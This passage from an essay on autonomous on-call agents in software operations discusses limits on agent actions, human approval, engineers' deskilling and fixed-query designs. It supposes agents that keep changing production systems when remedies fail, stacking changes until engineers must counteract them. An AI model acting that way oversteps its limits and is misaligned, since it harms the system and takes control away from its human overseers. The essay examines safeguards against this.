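In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) argues that an on-call agent is a form of control automation, like an autopilot, because operations work consists of actions that keep a system healthy. An agent that can handle many different situations has to be complex, which makes it harder for people to predict. He expects agents to fix many incidents, but he worries about those they can't handle, where they try several remedies, make things worse, and leave people to separate the original fault from the effects of the agents' changes. Engineers may even have to counteract agents that keep making changes.

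At the shop, the agent might restore one setting, see no improvement, restore another and then add servers until the database runs out of connections. Doyle would then have to deal with three changes as well as the original fault. Google's AI Operator also tries to find a new remedy when its first one fails, but Google limits how fast agents can act and lets engineers stop them. The shop can prevent most of this by allowing only one unattended change per incident. If the failures continue, the script undoes the change and pages Doyle, and the agent can make no further changes once she accepts the incident.

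Some evidence from before agents were common supports Hochstein's concern. *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) analysed 189 published incident reports that involved automation and found that people had to intervene in 75% of them. This shows that people still have to be able to step in, but not that automation fails three times in four, because companies rarely write reports about problems that a program fixed quietly.

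Tane and Hochstein disagree less if the agent investigates everything but changes production only through pull requests. Tane wants most investigations to end with a pull request that an engineer accepts or rejects. Hochstein is talking about agents that act without asking. A team could accept Tane's case for having agents investigate first and still refuse to let them repair anything on their own.

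This compromise is open to Microsoft's objection that engineers who approve every step are still operating the system themselves. The objection matters more as the number of approvals grows. If each of the shop's 20 real incidents a month needs one approval, the burden is small, but a cloud provider with thousands of incidents can't work that way. Even Microsoft wants to keep human review for severe, irreversible actions.

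### Whether engineers can still take over

All of these proposals rely on an engineer to handle what the agent can't. Suppose four engineers share the shop's 20 real incidents a month, five each. If the agent takes 16, each engineer gets one, usually a hard one. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators are left with the difficult cases after losing the easy ones that kept them in practice.

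Papapanagiotou and colleagues think it is counterproductive to preserve manual skills artificially. They want engineers to design safety limits, check the answers used in tests, and supervise agents. Some skills can go, since nobody needs to type a command by hand if a tested script runs it. But Google still leaves new kinds of problems to people at L3, and its gold answers depend on experts who can tell whether a diagnosis is right.

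Research on pilots suggests that diagnosis is the skill most at risk from automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with various automatic systems switched off. The pilots still controlled the aircraft by hand reasonably well, but only one completed the navigation tasks without a significant error. When an altimeter failed without the usual warning, all 16 noticed something odd, but only 11 checked the other instruments and 12 left their assigned altitude. The study didn't test the same pilots before they got used to automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was on made more errors, which suggests that watching attentively may help.

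Medical studies disagree about whether using AI erodes doctors' skills. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who examined patients' bowels for growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, they found such growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards, though the two groups of patients may have differed. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after a period with AI. Without it, they found growths of at least five millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before and 30.0% after, with no sign of lost skill. The doctors in both studies still did the whole examination themselves, so they got much more practice than an engineer whose agent does the entire investigation.

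A better agent could leave people less able to catch errors when it fails. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that decides how much practice to pay for. With the best automated checker in the model, the organisation catches 99.3% of errors, compared with 86.8% with the weakest, but it stops paying for routine practice. When the checker first fails, staff catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% in the organisation with the weakest checker. These figures come from a calculation with assumed costs, and they show how the loss could happen but not how large it would be. New engineers may never acquire the skills they would need to take over, a risk that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises for people who use agents from the start.

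Some industries set a minimum amount of practice. Gan and Gan cite US rules under which a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to stay active, and an airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings within 90 days. The shop could have each engineer diagnose, without the agent, one incident a month from its replay set, and record how often the diagnoses are correct. If the scores fall, people should handle more of the ordinary incidents without the agent.

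### Fixed queries and one summary

A team can also decide that its agent already has too much freedom. In Tolkachev's design, an engineer chooses the queries for each type of alert in advance, and a script runs them all at once when the alert arrives. The model only writes a paragraph about the results, and the on-call engineer receives that paragraph with the raw data.

Tolkachev illustrates the reason with a slow checkout. An agent blames a release from 14 minutes earlier and recommends a rollback, but the real cause is a program that has kept a database operation open for 18 hours. The release is the more obvious explanation, and the engineer spends 20 of the incident's 23 minutes pursuing it. Giving the agent more data wouldn't have helped, because it had already fetched the data that showed the real cause.

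With fixed queries, the engineer sees the same evidence every time, and a colleague can review any change to the list. Fixed queries are also faster and cheaper, because an agent that works step by step has to reread its earlier results at each step. But the model can still pick the wrong cause or invent a number, and a query can return nothing, without an error, after someone renames a column. The design also needs an engineer experienced enough to overrule the summary. Tolkachev offers no measurements, and in tests by Lu and colleagues, the best agents were those that could keep asking new questions.

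For the checkout alert, a fixed list of queries would almost certainly have included recent releases, and Doyle could have used that to revert release 412. It probably wouldn't have included how long each connection had been idle, because nobody had yet had a reason to check. The shop could run the fixed queries for every alert and let Doyle start the agent when they don't explain the fault. It could then add the agent's queries that found the cause to the fixed list.
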